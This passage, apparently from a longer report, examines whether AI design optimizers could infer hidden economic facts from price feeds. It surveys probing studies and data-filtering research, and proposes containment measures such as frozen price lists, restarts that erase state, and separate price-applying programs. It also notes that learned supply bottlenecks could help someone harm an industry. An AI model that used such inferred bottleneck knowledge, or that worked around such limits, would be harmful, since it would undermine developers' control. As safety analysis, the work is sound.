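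Alchian circulated a memorandum concluding that the fuel was lithium, and RAND made him withdraw it within days. The bomb the United States tested on March 1, 1954 was indeed fueled by a lithium compound, and its explosion was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected.

Alchian's later account of the prices was less accurate than his conclusion. He remembered the shares rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December. According to the records that Newhard collected, they fell to $3.50 in September 1953 and ended the year at $5.125. That 46 percent rise was large, but far smaller than the one he remembered. The shares reached $8.875 just before the test and passed $13 three weeks after it. Over 1954 they rose 461 percent, while shares in the companies that produced the other metals rose 61 to 64 percent.

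Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, checked whether the rise in late 1953 was unusual enough to justify Alchian's inference. Struby took January to July 1953 as the normal period and found that the lithium company's shares did significantly better than normal from mid-November into mid-December. But the result depends on which months count as normal. If the normal period ends a month earlier, the evidence falls below the usual standard of significance. If it also includes most of 1954, the gains are mostly insignificant until the end of March, after the bomb test.

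Struby suggests a competing explanation, which is that people who knew in advance about the company's November 30, 1953 report may have bought the shares. The report showed revenue per share for the first three quarters of the year at eight times the figure for the year before. The two explanations could overlap if some of that revenue came from the weapons program.

Alchian used only public information, but he had plenty of it. He knew that the government was developing a hydrogen bomb, had a short list of metals that might be in it, and could look up who produced each one. Newhard points out that in 1952 *Popular Science* had already called lithium "the H Bomb metal" and speculated that bombs might contain it. Alchian needed the share prices only to pick out one of four candidates, and there was already a reason to suspect lithium. He could not have learned from the prices how the bomb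 worked or, without the list of metals, that lithium had anything to do with a bomb.

An optimizer given only raw-material prices might have missed this clue. Lithium's price was not regularly quoted at the time. Annual figures show that it rose between 1953 and 1954 but stayed below its 1952 level after adjusting for inflation. The clue was in the price of a company's shares, which reflected what investors expected lithium to earn. A design optimizer has no obvious need for share prices, so its developers could leave them out of its data feed with little loss.

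### Price changes that nobody can explain

Alchian knew which companies to look at. If he had searched the whole stock market for unexplained gains, he would probably have found many shares that rose 46 percent in a few months for reasons unrelated to bombs. Economists have often struggled to explain why a price moved, even when they had far more information than the price.

Roll (1984), in *Orange Juice and Weather*, studied frozen orange juice futures, whose prices should have been easy to explain. Almost all of America's frozen orange juice came from the area around Orlando, Florida, where a freeze can ruin the crop. Roll compared changes in futures prices with errors in the official weather forecasts, because those errors are the part of the weather that people could not have read about in advance. The prices contained some information about the weather, since they helped predict errors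 in the temperature forecasts. But surprises in the weather explained only a small fraction of the movement in prices, and Roll could not explain most of the rest.

An average over all days may understate how much weather matters, because a few degrees make little difference to an orange tree until the temperature approaches freezing. A severe freeze could still obviously affect the price, but on most days a person could infer little about the weather in Florida from the price of orange juice.

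Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1989), in *What Moves Stock Prices?*, found a similar problem in the stock market as a whole. News about the economy explained no more than about a third of the variation in returns. They also could find no major news to account for many of the market's largest one-day movements since the Second World War.

These results suggest that it is very hard to work out causes from a single price. If researchers can't identify a cause for most of the movement in prices even when they have the news, an optimizer is unlikely to identify one from the price alone. It is also easy to find false causes, because almost any large movement will coincide with some event.

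They are less of an obstacle when an optimizer can compare prices in different places. As in the three towns, a rise that affects every place equally leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Donaldson removes this kind of shared movement by allowing for each salt's price in each year. In electricity, prices at different nodes can show that a line is full, however much the general price of power varies. Orange juice futures and stock indexes offer no such comparison, which may be partly why their movements are so hard to explain.

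### Why electricity is a favorable case

The electricity studies recovered more hidden structure than the others, but their success depends on how electricity markets set prices. Hortacsu states that the method used on the Midcontinent data requires a market that allocates goods optimally, with prices that match the solution to that optimization problem. Electricity markets are designed to come close to this. A single operator solves the problem, its general form is public, and physical laws determine how power divides between the lines. Researchers can therefore start from known equations and look for the missing numbers.

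The data are also unusually good. Operators publish prices for every node, as often as every five minutes, and Liang and Dvorkin report that fewer than 0.1 percent of real-time intervals have needed a price correction since 2009. But Liang and Dvorkin warn that the operators' actual price calculation includes more constraints than researchers' models do, and that operators sometimes adjust it by hand.

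Electricity prices are so informative about the system behind them because a single optimizer calculates them from everyone's offers. This makes them very nearly the numbers that Hayek's imaginary single mind would have used, which is somewhat ironic, because he admired prices for making a central planner unnecessary.

Most prices in a parts catalogue are set differently. A motor's price may depend on a contract signed last year, a discount for a large customer, or a manager's guess about what a competitor will charge. Suppliers don't publish an equation that combines these factors, and they may leave a price unchanged for months while their costs change. An optimizer working backward from such prices would have to discover the form of the relationship as well as the missing numbers, using fewer and less reliable observations.

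## Whether trained AI systems turn prices into knowledge of an economy

Donaldson and the electricity researchers chose their methods to find hidden structure in prices. Developers, by contrast, train a design optimizer to find cheap designs, or perhaps also to predict prices, so any knowledge of the economy would have to form as a by-product. Researchers have looked for such by-products in systems trained on games, maps and planetary orbits, and more recently on share prices.

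### How researchers look for an internal model

AI researchers call this kind of by-product a world model. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, uses the term for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps a system understand, predict or decide. A world model can be very small, such as one that represents only the fact that tin travels from town A to town B. Zhu notes that a system can learn to act well without an explicit world model, but that it often has to capture parts of the environment implicitly to do so. The theorem on causal models implies something similar for agents that cope with enough changes.

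The most common test is probing. A neural network calculates long lists of numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. Suppose a network predicts tomorrow's tin prices in the three towns, and a researcher knows from other records on which days the road from A to B was closed. She records the activations on many days and fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the activations, to estimate whether the road was closed. If the formula also works on days she left out of the fitting, the activations contain information about the road. When the hidden fact is a quantity, researchers usually report R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average.

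A probe might score highly even if the network has learned nothing, because the gap between the first two prices already shows that the road is closed. Careful researchers therefore run the same test on the raw input and on an untrained network with random settings. A network may also contain information that it doesn't use, so researchers change the activations directly and see whether the output changes to match.

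Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026), in *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, applied these checks to Toto, a model that forecasts measurements from computer systems. Their probes distinguished short from medium sampling intervals better than the best model they trained on the raw data, scoring 0.77 against 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the raw data predicted how many measurements each record contained far better than the probes did, scoring 0.96 against 0.47. They also replaced some of Toto's activations with ones from records that were about to become erratic. The probe's reading rose as intended, but Toto's forecasts did not consistently become more erratic.

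Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, instead tested how a model generalizes. In the board game Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned to predict moves, assigned each board a 0 or a 1 at random, and trained the networks further on a few examples. If a network represents games as boards, it should give the same answer for any two sequences that lead to the same board. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, scored 0.70 on this test after training on 20 million games, where 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer scored 0.71. Some other kinds of network improved a lot with training, but none came close to 1.

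When trained to draw the board, the networks often drew it wrongly but still got the set of legal next moves right. They seem to have learned little more about the board than they needed to predict moves. Similarly, a network that predicts tin prices could treat a flooded mine and a surge in demand as one event without predicting prices any less accurately, if both lead to the same future prices.

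### Planets and taxis

In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. Then they trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The researchers tried five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. A comparison model given the planets' true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

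Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to the form of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and their network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and varied how many past positions their networks were given. A network given 100 represented the shape of each planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less precisely (about 0.9). A network given only two represented the force with an R² of about 0.999. They measured this with probes, so their results don't show whether the second network would pass Vafa and colleagues' test.

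The network that fitted ellipses made the better long-range predictions. A price predictor given a long price history might also do well by extending familiar patterns, such as seasonal swings and steady gaps between towns, without representing any mines or roads. What it learns could depend on a setting, such as how many days of prices it takes as input at once, that its developers chose for other reasons.

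*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) also warns economists that different tests can lead to different conclusions about the same network. In 2024, for example, Vafa and others trained a network on random routes through Manhattan. It received each ride's origin and destination and learned to predict the next turn. Its turns were legal 99 percent of the time, but when the researchers reconstructed a street map from its output, the map looked nothing like Manhattan. They concluded that the network was very far from having learned the real street map.

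Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in the same network's activations. For 99.6 percent of the 4,516 intersections, they could identify the intersection from the activations at least nine times in ten. They also edited the activations to move the taxi's represented position next to its destination. For 99.3 percent of the intersections they could test, at least one such edit made the network finish the ride correctly from the new position. The network's illegal turns came from errors in tracking the taxi's position on the map, mostly on long rides unlike those in its training data.

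A network that had only predicted turns still formed a street map, and its mistakes hid the map from researchers for two years. Anyone who wants an optimizer to be ignorant of the economy therefore has reason to be wary of treating its mistakes about the economy as proof that it knows nothing.

### Tests on market data

The tests closest to a price feed use financial markets. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Emergent Latent-State Computation under Stochastic Volatility*, simulated six assets with volatility that drifted over time. Let r be an asset's return on one day and h its hidden volatility level. The simulation sets:

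r = e^(h/2) × random noise

The noise has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so the average of r² is e^h. Small networks received 21 days of returns and learned to forecast the next day's r². They never received h, but probes recovered it with a typical R² of 0.80 to 0.91. The task more or less required the networks to estimate h, because the best forecast of r² is an estimate of e^h.

In a harder test, Acero (2026, *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?*) trained transformers to predict the next message in a simulated stock exchange, where each message is an order or a cancellation. In one simulation the messages came from four kinds of trader, including trend followers, who buy after the price rises, and market makers, who keep offers open on both sides. The transformer received only the public messages. A probe recovered the trend followers' share of the market with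 an R² of 0.92, compared with 0.52 from standard summary statistics and 0.42 from an untrained network. The probe's advantage was small for market makers, with an R² of 0.97 compared with 0.92 from summary statistics. The transformer had inferred something about who was placing the orders, though it was trained only to predict the next message.

In another simulation, Acero kept the amount of training data fixed and varied how many different sets of market conditions it came from. A network trained on one set failed on new conditions, but one trained on 256 sets did about as well as one trained on unlimited variety. Larger networks and more data made little difference beyond a modest level. This fits Rigobon's result that a few turbulent years can be more informative than many quiet ones.

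Results from real markets are more modest. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of a State-Space Foundation Model*, Mohl, Bismuth and colleagues (2026) trained a network on four years of order messages for eight large American companies. Probes of the network's internal state recovered recent buying pressure with an R² of 0.59, compared with 0.01 for an untrained network, and the result held for two companies outside the training data. When the researchers pushed the internal state toward more buying pressure, the network gave buy orders a higher probability, so it seems to use this information. But buying pressure is a summary of the messages and shows little about the economy behind the shares. The same internal state predicted the next price movement with an R² of only 0.04.

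In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) retracted an earlier version's claim that their network's activations identified rising, falling and sideways markets perfectly. They had trained the network on about 21 years of daily data for fifty large American companies. They later noticed that three of its inputs had helped to define the market labels, and that they had also trained it to classify markets as a side task. Under stricter conditions the score fell from 1.00 to 0.40, about the same as a simple method got from the raw inputs (0.44) or from an untrained network (0.36). A few of the trained network's features still tracked measures of financial stress that were not among its inputs.

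Researchers have also probed general forecasting models trained on many kinds of time series. *Dynamical Parameters* (2026) lists trend, frequency, periodicity, phase and amplitude as the properties that probes have recovered from these models. These properties describe the shape of a series but not what produced it.

*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) tested how well networks generalize in simulated economies of the kind that central banks study. The networks predicted an economy's next state from its current state and the shock about to hit it, which is far more information than a price feed contains. They did well in ordinary conditions, but their errors were up to about 40 times as large under very rare shocks. Some also did badly after the simulated government changed its policy, so a network can evidently track an economy for a long time without learning what would happen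 if the rules changed. Training on artificial data that included rare shocks and other policies roughly halved the errors under rare shocks. It cut the errors after a policy change by a factor of 10 to 280 when the new policy took the economy into unfamiliar territory.

None of these tests used the prices of ordinary goods across regions, and nobody seems to have published one that did. Existing tests of financial language models mostly measure forecasting, trading or the quality of decisions, according to *Can LLMs Understand What They Predict?* (2026). The paper proposes giving a model an event and a price history and asking it to draw a graph of the causes. Because nobody can observe the true graph, the score depends on how much the model's graph helps to reconstruct the market's behavior. Historical goods prices could avoid this problem. Historians know when each stretch of Indian railroad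 opened, so researchers could train a network on Donaldson's salt prices, without a map, and probe it for the railroads, but his 7,345 prices might be too few.

All the networks in these tests had to predict something. A design optimizer that developers score only on cost at today's prices does not have to predict anything, and none of this evidence suggests that it would learn about the economy anyway. If an optimizer has to forecast prices and its data are varied enough, it will probably represent some of the hidden conditions that help it forecast, though perhaps in a form that fails when conditions change.

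### Structure without names

A network might learn a great deal from a price panel without learning what any of the columns stood for. *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* (2026) describes a model that explains share prices with a handful of hidden factors. Several of the factors corresponded to industries, such as real estate and health care, though technology companies were spread across several factors. The researchers could name the factors because they knew each company's industry; without that information, the factors only group columns that move together.

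More data would not supply the names. Suppose developers swap the labels of columns 1 and 2 throughout a feed and train a second network on the result. The second network would learn the same structure with the two labels exchanged, and nothing in the numbers would show which version had the original labels. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) uses a similar set-up, in which a network gets 5,075 real cities under random ID numbers and has to work out their layout. The network could learn that city 4102 lies between two others but would have no way to tell that it is Lyon.

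An optimizer can use a pattern in prices without identifying its cause. Suppose a feed lists the daily prices of thousands of parts, and each price jumps on about one day in 100. If the jumps were independent, four particular parts would all jump on the same day about once in 100 million days. If the same four have done so five times in three years, they almost certainly have something in common, even allowing for the many groups of four in the catalogue. An optimizer could learn this and avoid designs that need all four. The shared jumps would not show whether the parts pass through the same port, contain metal from the same smelter, or share a supplier that updates their prices together.

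How a system can use such knowledge depends on the actions available to it. An optimizer usually specifies parts by the same codes that appear in its price feed. If it has learned that part 4417 is a bottleneck, it can use less or more of that part in its designs without knowing what the part is. With enough customers, it could relieve the shortage or make it worse. But it couldn't bribe a port official or break into a smelter's computers, because both require facts that part codes don't contain. A person with the key to the codes could supply some of those facts, so the structure the optimizer has learned might be more dangerous if someone else used it than if the optimizer did.

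### Naming a hidden city

Some systems can supply names themselves, because they already hold a lot of information about the world. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024) reports an early demonstration with GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers chose five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) and gave each a label such as City 50337. They trained the model further on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the city's distance or compass direction from a known city at least 2,000 kilometers away. They added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorized.

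The statements identified a city only in combination. If City 50337 is 16,900 kilometers from Sydney, it lies somewhere on a circle around Sydney. The distance from a second city usually leaves two possible points, and the distance from a third determines which is correct. GPT-3.5 had to combine the statements during training, because the researchers' questions didn't include them. When asked which city a label stood for, it gave the right name 56 percent of the time on average. It could also often distinguish the city's typical food from the foods of neighboring countries. GPT-4, a stronger model, did better.

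The statements did not mention food or countries. GPT-3.5 had learned those facts, and where Sydney is, from its original training text, and it needed the new data only to connect them to a label. Similarly, a model that has learned geography could treat trade costs as rough distances. If one column in its feed is labelled "tin, Singapore", the trade costs between Singapore and the other places limit where those places can be. Dates could also help, since a sudden gap between the prices in two columns might match a port closure described in the model's training text.

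Treutlein and colleagues cautioned that performance was unreliable, that the data sets were made for the purpose, and that models of the time were unlikely to manage anything similar where it would matter for safety. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, also found limits in two smaller models. They added meaningless new words to a model's vocabulary and trained it on relations between them, such as which item is smaller. When trained on only the minimum facts needed to work out the rest, both models averaged 45 percent on new yes-or-no questions. The researchers called this inconclusive because it was above the 39 percent a model would get by answering yes and no as often as the training data did, but below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Extra and contrasting examples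 helped, as varied examples did in Acero's simulations, and the better model reached 65 percent against a baseline of 49.

These experiments probably understate what a current general-purpose model could do with a price feed. Both sets of researchers stopped their models from reasoning step by step, and Treutlein and colleagues used models now several generations old. Zhu describes today's language models as broadly capable of reasoning and using tools. Such a model could load a price panel, calculate the gaps between columns and compare them with what it knows about ports and mines, roughly as a human economist would.

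### Specialized optimizers and general-purpose models

The ignorance argument holds in a weaker form for a system trained only on physics and prices. Such a system could learn which prices move together and where trade costs have changed, especially if it has to forecast, but columns labeled only with codes could not teach it which real places or firms were involved, or what a strike is. Real price feeds often contain more than these columns, and a supplier's name or a product description would give the system a starting point for learning such things.

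The argument fails for a general-purpose model because its training text already covers tin mines, tariffs and shipping routes. The model therefore starts with probabilities for the possible causes of a price change, and each new price can shift them. Alchian was in much the same position when he looked up the share prices, because he already had a short list of metals. The model only has to find out what has changed since its training ended, rather than discover the economy from prices.

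It is unclear how much design work in 2026 uses each kind of system. SCENT and ASKCOS are specialized tools for chemists, but a general-purpose model can also run specialized tools for an engineer. The optimizer may then contain no knowledge of the economy, but the combined system includes whatever knowledge the general-purpose model has. Drexler described a similar danger, of people combining safe specialized systems into an unsafe whole.

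### What Hayek might have replied

Hayek would probably have doubted that either kind of system could learn the facts that matter most. These include what he called "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a surplus stock that someone could draw on when supplies fail. He wrote in 1945 that such knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", which lump unlike things together.

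That reason is weaker for a modern price feed, which can list every part from every supplier separately, every day. But many circumstances never affect a price. A surplus stock that its owner hasn't offered for sale doesn't appear in a catalogue. Even when a circumstance changes a price, the circumstance may end before anyone has enough data to recognize it. Hayek was writing about circumstances of "the fleeting moment", and a network trained on years of prices learns mainly what recurs.

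In a 1964 essay on complex phenomena, Hayek argued that a theory of something as complicated as a market can predict the kind of pattern that will appear, but not the particular events that make it up. This describes the optimizer with the four linked parts quite well, since it has learned that their prices jump together but cannot predict when they will next jump.

However, the system may need only the pattern. The factory's choice between copper and aluminium depended on whether its two copper suppliers tended to fail together, not on when the next failure would occur. Patterns also last longer than particulars. If half an industry depends on one smelter this year, it probably will next year too, and knowing this would help both a designer and anyone who wanted to harm the industry.

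Hayek's argument was strong against central planners, who have to decide what each half-idle machine should do tomorrow. An optimizer has a much smaller job and can leave those decisions to the machines' owners.

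## Restricting the prices a design system sees

Developers choose what goes into a price feed, so if an optimizer could infer too much from a full price panel, they can give it less data. Every cut limits what the optimizer can infer, but some cuts make its designs more expensive.

| Price feed | What an optimizer could infer | Effect on its designs |
|---|---|---|
| No prices | Nothing about scarcity | It can't choose between copper and aluminium, so something else has to |
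| One frozen list | Which goods were scarce that day, and a little about suppliers' costs | Choices go wrong as relative prices change |
| One frozen list, goods renamed | The same patterns without names, unless other data identify the goods | About the same as with names |
| Current local prices | That a good has become scarcer, but rarely why | No loss if the factory buys today and gets what it orders |
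| Price histories | Which prices move together, and sometimes what kind of event moved them | Better choices when the factory buys later |
| Full panel with suppliers and regions | Trade costs, broken links and possible shared bottlenecks | Better choices of supplier, and some protection against shortages |

Suppose developers freeze the price list on a day when copper costs $8 a kilogram. The optimizer will keep choosing the copper cable whatever the price of copper does. If copper rises to $9, the factory pays 90 cents more per cable than it needed to, and at $14 it pays $11.40 more. If all prices rose by the same proportion, the optimizer's choice would still be the cheapest.

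Developers could replace the list every month, but an optimizer that kept the old lists would have a price history within a few years. Current prices would also become a history if the optimizer kept them. To prevent this, developers would have to restart the optimizer from a saved state after each job, as Drexler proposed for his learners.

### What one list reveals

Even a single list can contain clues about the firms behind it, because suppliers often charge less per item on larger orders. Suppose a supplier charges $7 each for 100 brackets and $2.50 each for 1,000. If its prices just cover a fixed cost per order, F, and a cost per bracket, c, then:

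c + F/100 = 7

c + F/1,000 = 2.50

The solution is F = 500 and c = 2. Two catalogue entries suggest that the supplier spends $500 setting up an order and $2 making each bracket.

Schotanus, in *A Basic Foundation for Unravelling Quantity Discounts*, uses a more flexible formula to give buyers this kind of insight:

p(q) = m + S/q^η

Here q is the size of the order, m is the price per item that very large orders approach, S is how much more a single item costs than m, and η sets how fast the discount grows. The formula reduces to the bracket formula when η = 1. Schotanus fitted it to 66 discount schedules from academic papers, online shops and offers to purchasing groups, and found that it approximated them very reliably.

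But the formula can fit a supplier's prices well and still imply the wrong costs. In one of Schotanus's examples, the price falls from $50 for orders of 1,000 to $33.50 for orders of 200,000. The formula matches every price in the schedule to within $1.50 and implies a minimum of $13.37. Yet it also implies that items in an order of a billion would still cost about $21 each, so the $13.37 is an extrapolation far beyond the supplier's schedule. Schotanus also notes that sellers use discounts for other reasons, such as charging different customers different prices. An optimizer could therefore get only a rough, unreliable estimate of a supplier's costs this way.

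Developers could remove the clue by listing one price per part. The optimizer would then miss some savings, because the list wouldn't show that using the same bracket in two places earns a discount.

### Hiding the names

Renaming the goods seems to have little downside, and the best evidence that it can work comes from share trading. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave language models price and volume data for 300 Chinese companies. One model recommended buying more shares in a company it called a "defensive blue-chip", although nothing in the data said what the company did. When the researchers hid the companies' identities but kept the numbers the same, the model did not trade in any of the 25 trials.

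They then asked ten leading models to identify companies from data with the names and dates hidden. The best model's first guess was right 3 percent of the time. The model they studied most closely reasoned differently when it saw the names, but its median return was about the same, at −2.11 percent with names and dates and −1.83 percent without them.

These models had to rely on memory. A system that could search real price records would probably do much better, because several years of daily prices are likely to match only one published series.

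Materials are also harder to disguise than shares. A design optimizer needs its inputs' physical properties, and copper's density and resistivity identify it even if the list gives it another name. Written product descriptions can be even more revealing. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) compares two ways of removing identities from company transcripts and reports that a small language model could still name 67 percent of the firms after one method and 9 percent after the other. Developers would probably do better to hide suppliers, places and dates, which an optimizer doesn't need in order to choose a metal.

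### A limit on what a feed can teach

Information theory limits how much an optimizer can learn from the prices it receives. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 price levels, so a list of 5,000 prices at 10 bits each contains at most 50,000 bits, about as many as a thousand words of plain text. Prices for the same goods on 2,500 days in 20 regions contain up to 2.5 billion bits, about as many as 500 novels. The real amounts are smaller because prices that move together repeat much of the same information.

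Let E be the economy, F the feed and M the trained optimizer. If the economy can affect the optimizer only through the feed, the three form a chain, E → F → M, and the data-processing inequality holds:

I(E; M) ≤ I(E; F)

I stands for mutual information, the average number of bits of uncertainty about one thing that learning another removes. Processing the feed can't produce information about the economy that the feed lacks. Since the feed can't carry more information than it has bits, an optimizer with one frozen list can get at most 50,000 bits of information about the economy from it.

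This limit doesn't show that the optimizer learns anything. A list of random numbers can have just as many bits and contain no information about any economy, and a network may ignore useful patterns. A low limit also doesn't rule out an important discovery, since Alchian needed only two bits to pick lithium out of four metals.

The inequality also assumes that information about the economy reaches the optimizer only through the feed. It could also arrive through a customer's request, a product description or the training score. Suppose developers hide all prices but score designs on total cost. If two designs are identical except that one uses an extra kilogram of copper, the difference between their scores is the price of that copper. With enough varied designs, the optimizer could work out every price, so the score has to count as part of the feed.

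Developers could avoid much of the problem by training the optimizer on randomly generated prices, which contain no information about the real economy. The best rule for a purchase today (such as switching to aluminium when copper passes $8.57) is the same in every economy, so the optimizer can learn it from these prices. In use, it would receive today's real prices, and a restart would then erase them. This looks like the easiest way to get good same-day designs from an optimizer that retains no information about the economy. It wouldn't help a factory that buys next year, because random prices contain no real patterns to forecast from.

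### Applying prices afterwards

The strictest arrangement gives the optimizer no prices, even when it is in use. The optimizer returns every design that no other design beats. One design beats another if it meets the same requirements with no more of any input and less of at least one. A simple separate program then multiplies each design's input quantities by current prices and picks the cheapest design.

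Here are the two cables again, with two extra designs for illustration. Aluminium costs $3 a kilogram and a set of fittings costs $15.

| Design | Copper (kg) | Aluminium (kg) | Sets of fittings | Cost with copper at $8 | Cost with copper at $9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | $16.80 | $18.90 |
| Aluminium | 0 | 1 | 1 | $18.00 | $18.00 |
| Hybrid | 1.05 | 0.5 | 1 | $24.90 | $25.95 |
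| Oversized aluminium | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | $18.60 | $18.60 |

The optimizer can discard the oversized cable without prices, because the ordinary aluminium cable uses less aluminium and no more of anything else. It returns the other three, and the program then picks copper at $8 and aluminium at $9, as an optimizer with prices would.

Choosing from the list doesn't raise the cost in general either, as long as the list is complete. A design that beats another never costs more, whatever the prices, so the list always includes a design as cheap as the cheapest one overall. The program is also short enough for a person to check, and the factory can add forecasts or delivery records to it without giving the optimizer access to them.

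The hybrid cable is on the list although it is never the cheapest. An average of the copper and aluminium cables would use 1.05 kg of copper, 0.5 kg of aluminium and half a set of fittings, at a cost midway between theirs. The hybrid uses the same amounts of metal but half a set more fittings, so at least one of the two plain cables is always cheaper.

An optimizer could use geometry alone to drop designs that can't be the cheapest at any set of prices. *Multi-criteria Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis* (2011) proves that, for a large number of random designs with two inputs, on average only between half and five sixths of the unbeaten ones can be the cheapest at some set of prices. The share was about 70 percent in its experiments.

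The trouble is that the list grows quickly with the number of inputs. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, study n random designs whose quantities of d inputs are independent of each other. For a fixed number of inputs and very large n, the average number of unbeaten designs is about:

(ln n)^(d−1) / (d−1)!

For a million designs, this gives 14 unbeaten designs with two inputs, 95 with three, about 1,500 with five and about 50,000 with ten. (With ten inputs a million designs is still too few for the formula to be accurate, and the true average is about twice as high.)

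As the number of inputs grows, it becomes rare for one design to use less of every input than another. For two random designs and d inputs, the chance that the first uses less of every input than the second is 1/2^d. A set of n designs has about n² ordered pairs, so the expected number of pairs where this happens is about n²/2^d. For a million designs and 40 inputs, that is slightly less than one. Ilienko and Jin prove that the change from some such pairs to none comes at about 2.885 × ln n inputs. Well above that number, the optimizer would almost certainly return every design it had considered.

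Real designs aren't random, and if heavier designs use more of everything, the list is shorter. But a parts catalogue has thousands of inputs, and a design can't beat another that needs a different motor. A product with 20 slots and five interchangeable parts for each slot has about 95 trillion versions, none of which beats any other. Instead of listing them all, the optimizer can return the five options for each slot, and the program can choose the cheapest part for each slot.

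That stops working when the choices interact, such as when a cheaper motor needs a heavier frame. Developers could then combine inputs into groups, for example by using an old price list to fix the relative prices of all steels, so that steel counts as one input. The designs would be slightly worse, and the optimizer would still get a little price data.

Developers should also avoid reporting the program's choices back to the optimizer. If the optimizer had the aluminium cable's price, a report that the program had picked the copper cable would let it infer that copper was below $8.57. A single choice from eight designs carries at most three bits of information, but an optimizer that stored millions of choices could infer a lot about prices.

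### Filtering the training data

To keep a general-purpose model ignorant of the economy, developers would also have to remove material about the economy from its training text. Researchers have tried removing material on other subjects, mainly dangerous biology.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). To filter the training data, they first listed terms typical of biology that could help someone build a weapon. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, which was 8.42 percent of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version sent flagged documents from the final phase to a small classifier, which restored the harmless ones.

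The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. They scored at chance on one test of the unwanted knowledge that didn't show them the possible answers. They also resisted relearning it during 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been removed. Methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

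Filtering did not stop the models from using information they received later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A model that had never read about copper mining could presumably still use a news report about a strike, or a price panel, if someone put it in the prompt. Developers would therefore have to restrict what the model receives in use as well as in training.

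Other results suggest that filtering delays knowledge more than it prevents it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power, and the effect grew with model size. But Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, found that models regain withheld skills with little training. They trained a model on 3 percent of the usual number of documents about Rust, a programming language. After they restored the missing documents, the model closed half of its gap in predicting Rust terms with 2.1 percent of the training that an unfiltered model had needed to reach that level.

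Filtering may keep a model ignorant of a subject for longer if the model is also trained to do worse at it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also repeatedly trained their model to do worse on it. The model then needed over 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as it would have needed after filtering alone.

The study closest to the case of a specialized design optimizer tested models trained on protein sequences. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Larger filtered models still predicted the effects of mutations in viruses better than smaller ones, but the gain from size was only 36 percent of the gain in unfiltered models. The filtered models'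 remaining ability to predict these effects came from training on other proteins. Further training on the removed sequences restored nearly all the lost performance, for at most about $80 of computing time.

O'Brien and colleagues expect the scarcity of good data to be a bigger obstacle than computing costs for anyone trying to restore dangerous biological knowledge. Many prices are public, so data scarcity would do less to keep an optimizer ignorant of the economy.

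### Knowledge that no single record contains

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise facts that come from a small share of the documents. A mine's closure is such a fact, but the trade cost between two towns isn't if the optimizer infers it from prices. No entry in the panel states that cost, which appears in the difference between two whole columns. To hide it, developers would have to remove one of the columns or mix up the dates so that nobody could compare them.

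Marosi and Antal's chess experiment shows how much a model can learn when part of the data is withheld. They trained models on games in which nobody is ever in check, then tested them on the first check in other games. The models' top-ranked legal reply matched the player's move in 65 to 68 percent of games, compared with 68 to 71 percent for models trained on ordinary games. Other models, which saw checks but got no training on how to reply, gave about half their probability to moves that ignored the check. So the rest of the data had taught these models a lot about which replies were good, but had not reliably taught them that they had to respond to the check.

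*Connecting the Dots* tests whether censoring facts in training data keeps a model from learning them when hints remain, and its results with hidden cities suggest that often it doesn't. In another of its tasks, models trained only on the outcomes of individual coin flips could identify whether a coin was biased. This is similar to inferring from old price lists how often the price of copper jumps.

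But a model can't rebuild everything. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) made three models unlearn 20 well-known algorithms, then asked them to solve the same problems. For nine of the 20, no model recovered the algorithm without hints. Causes that leave only a faint pattern in prices may be similarly hard to recover.

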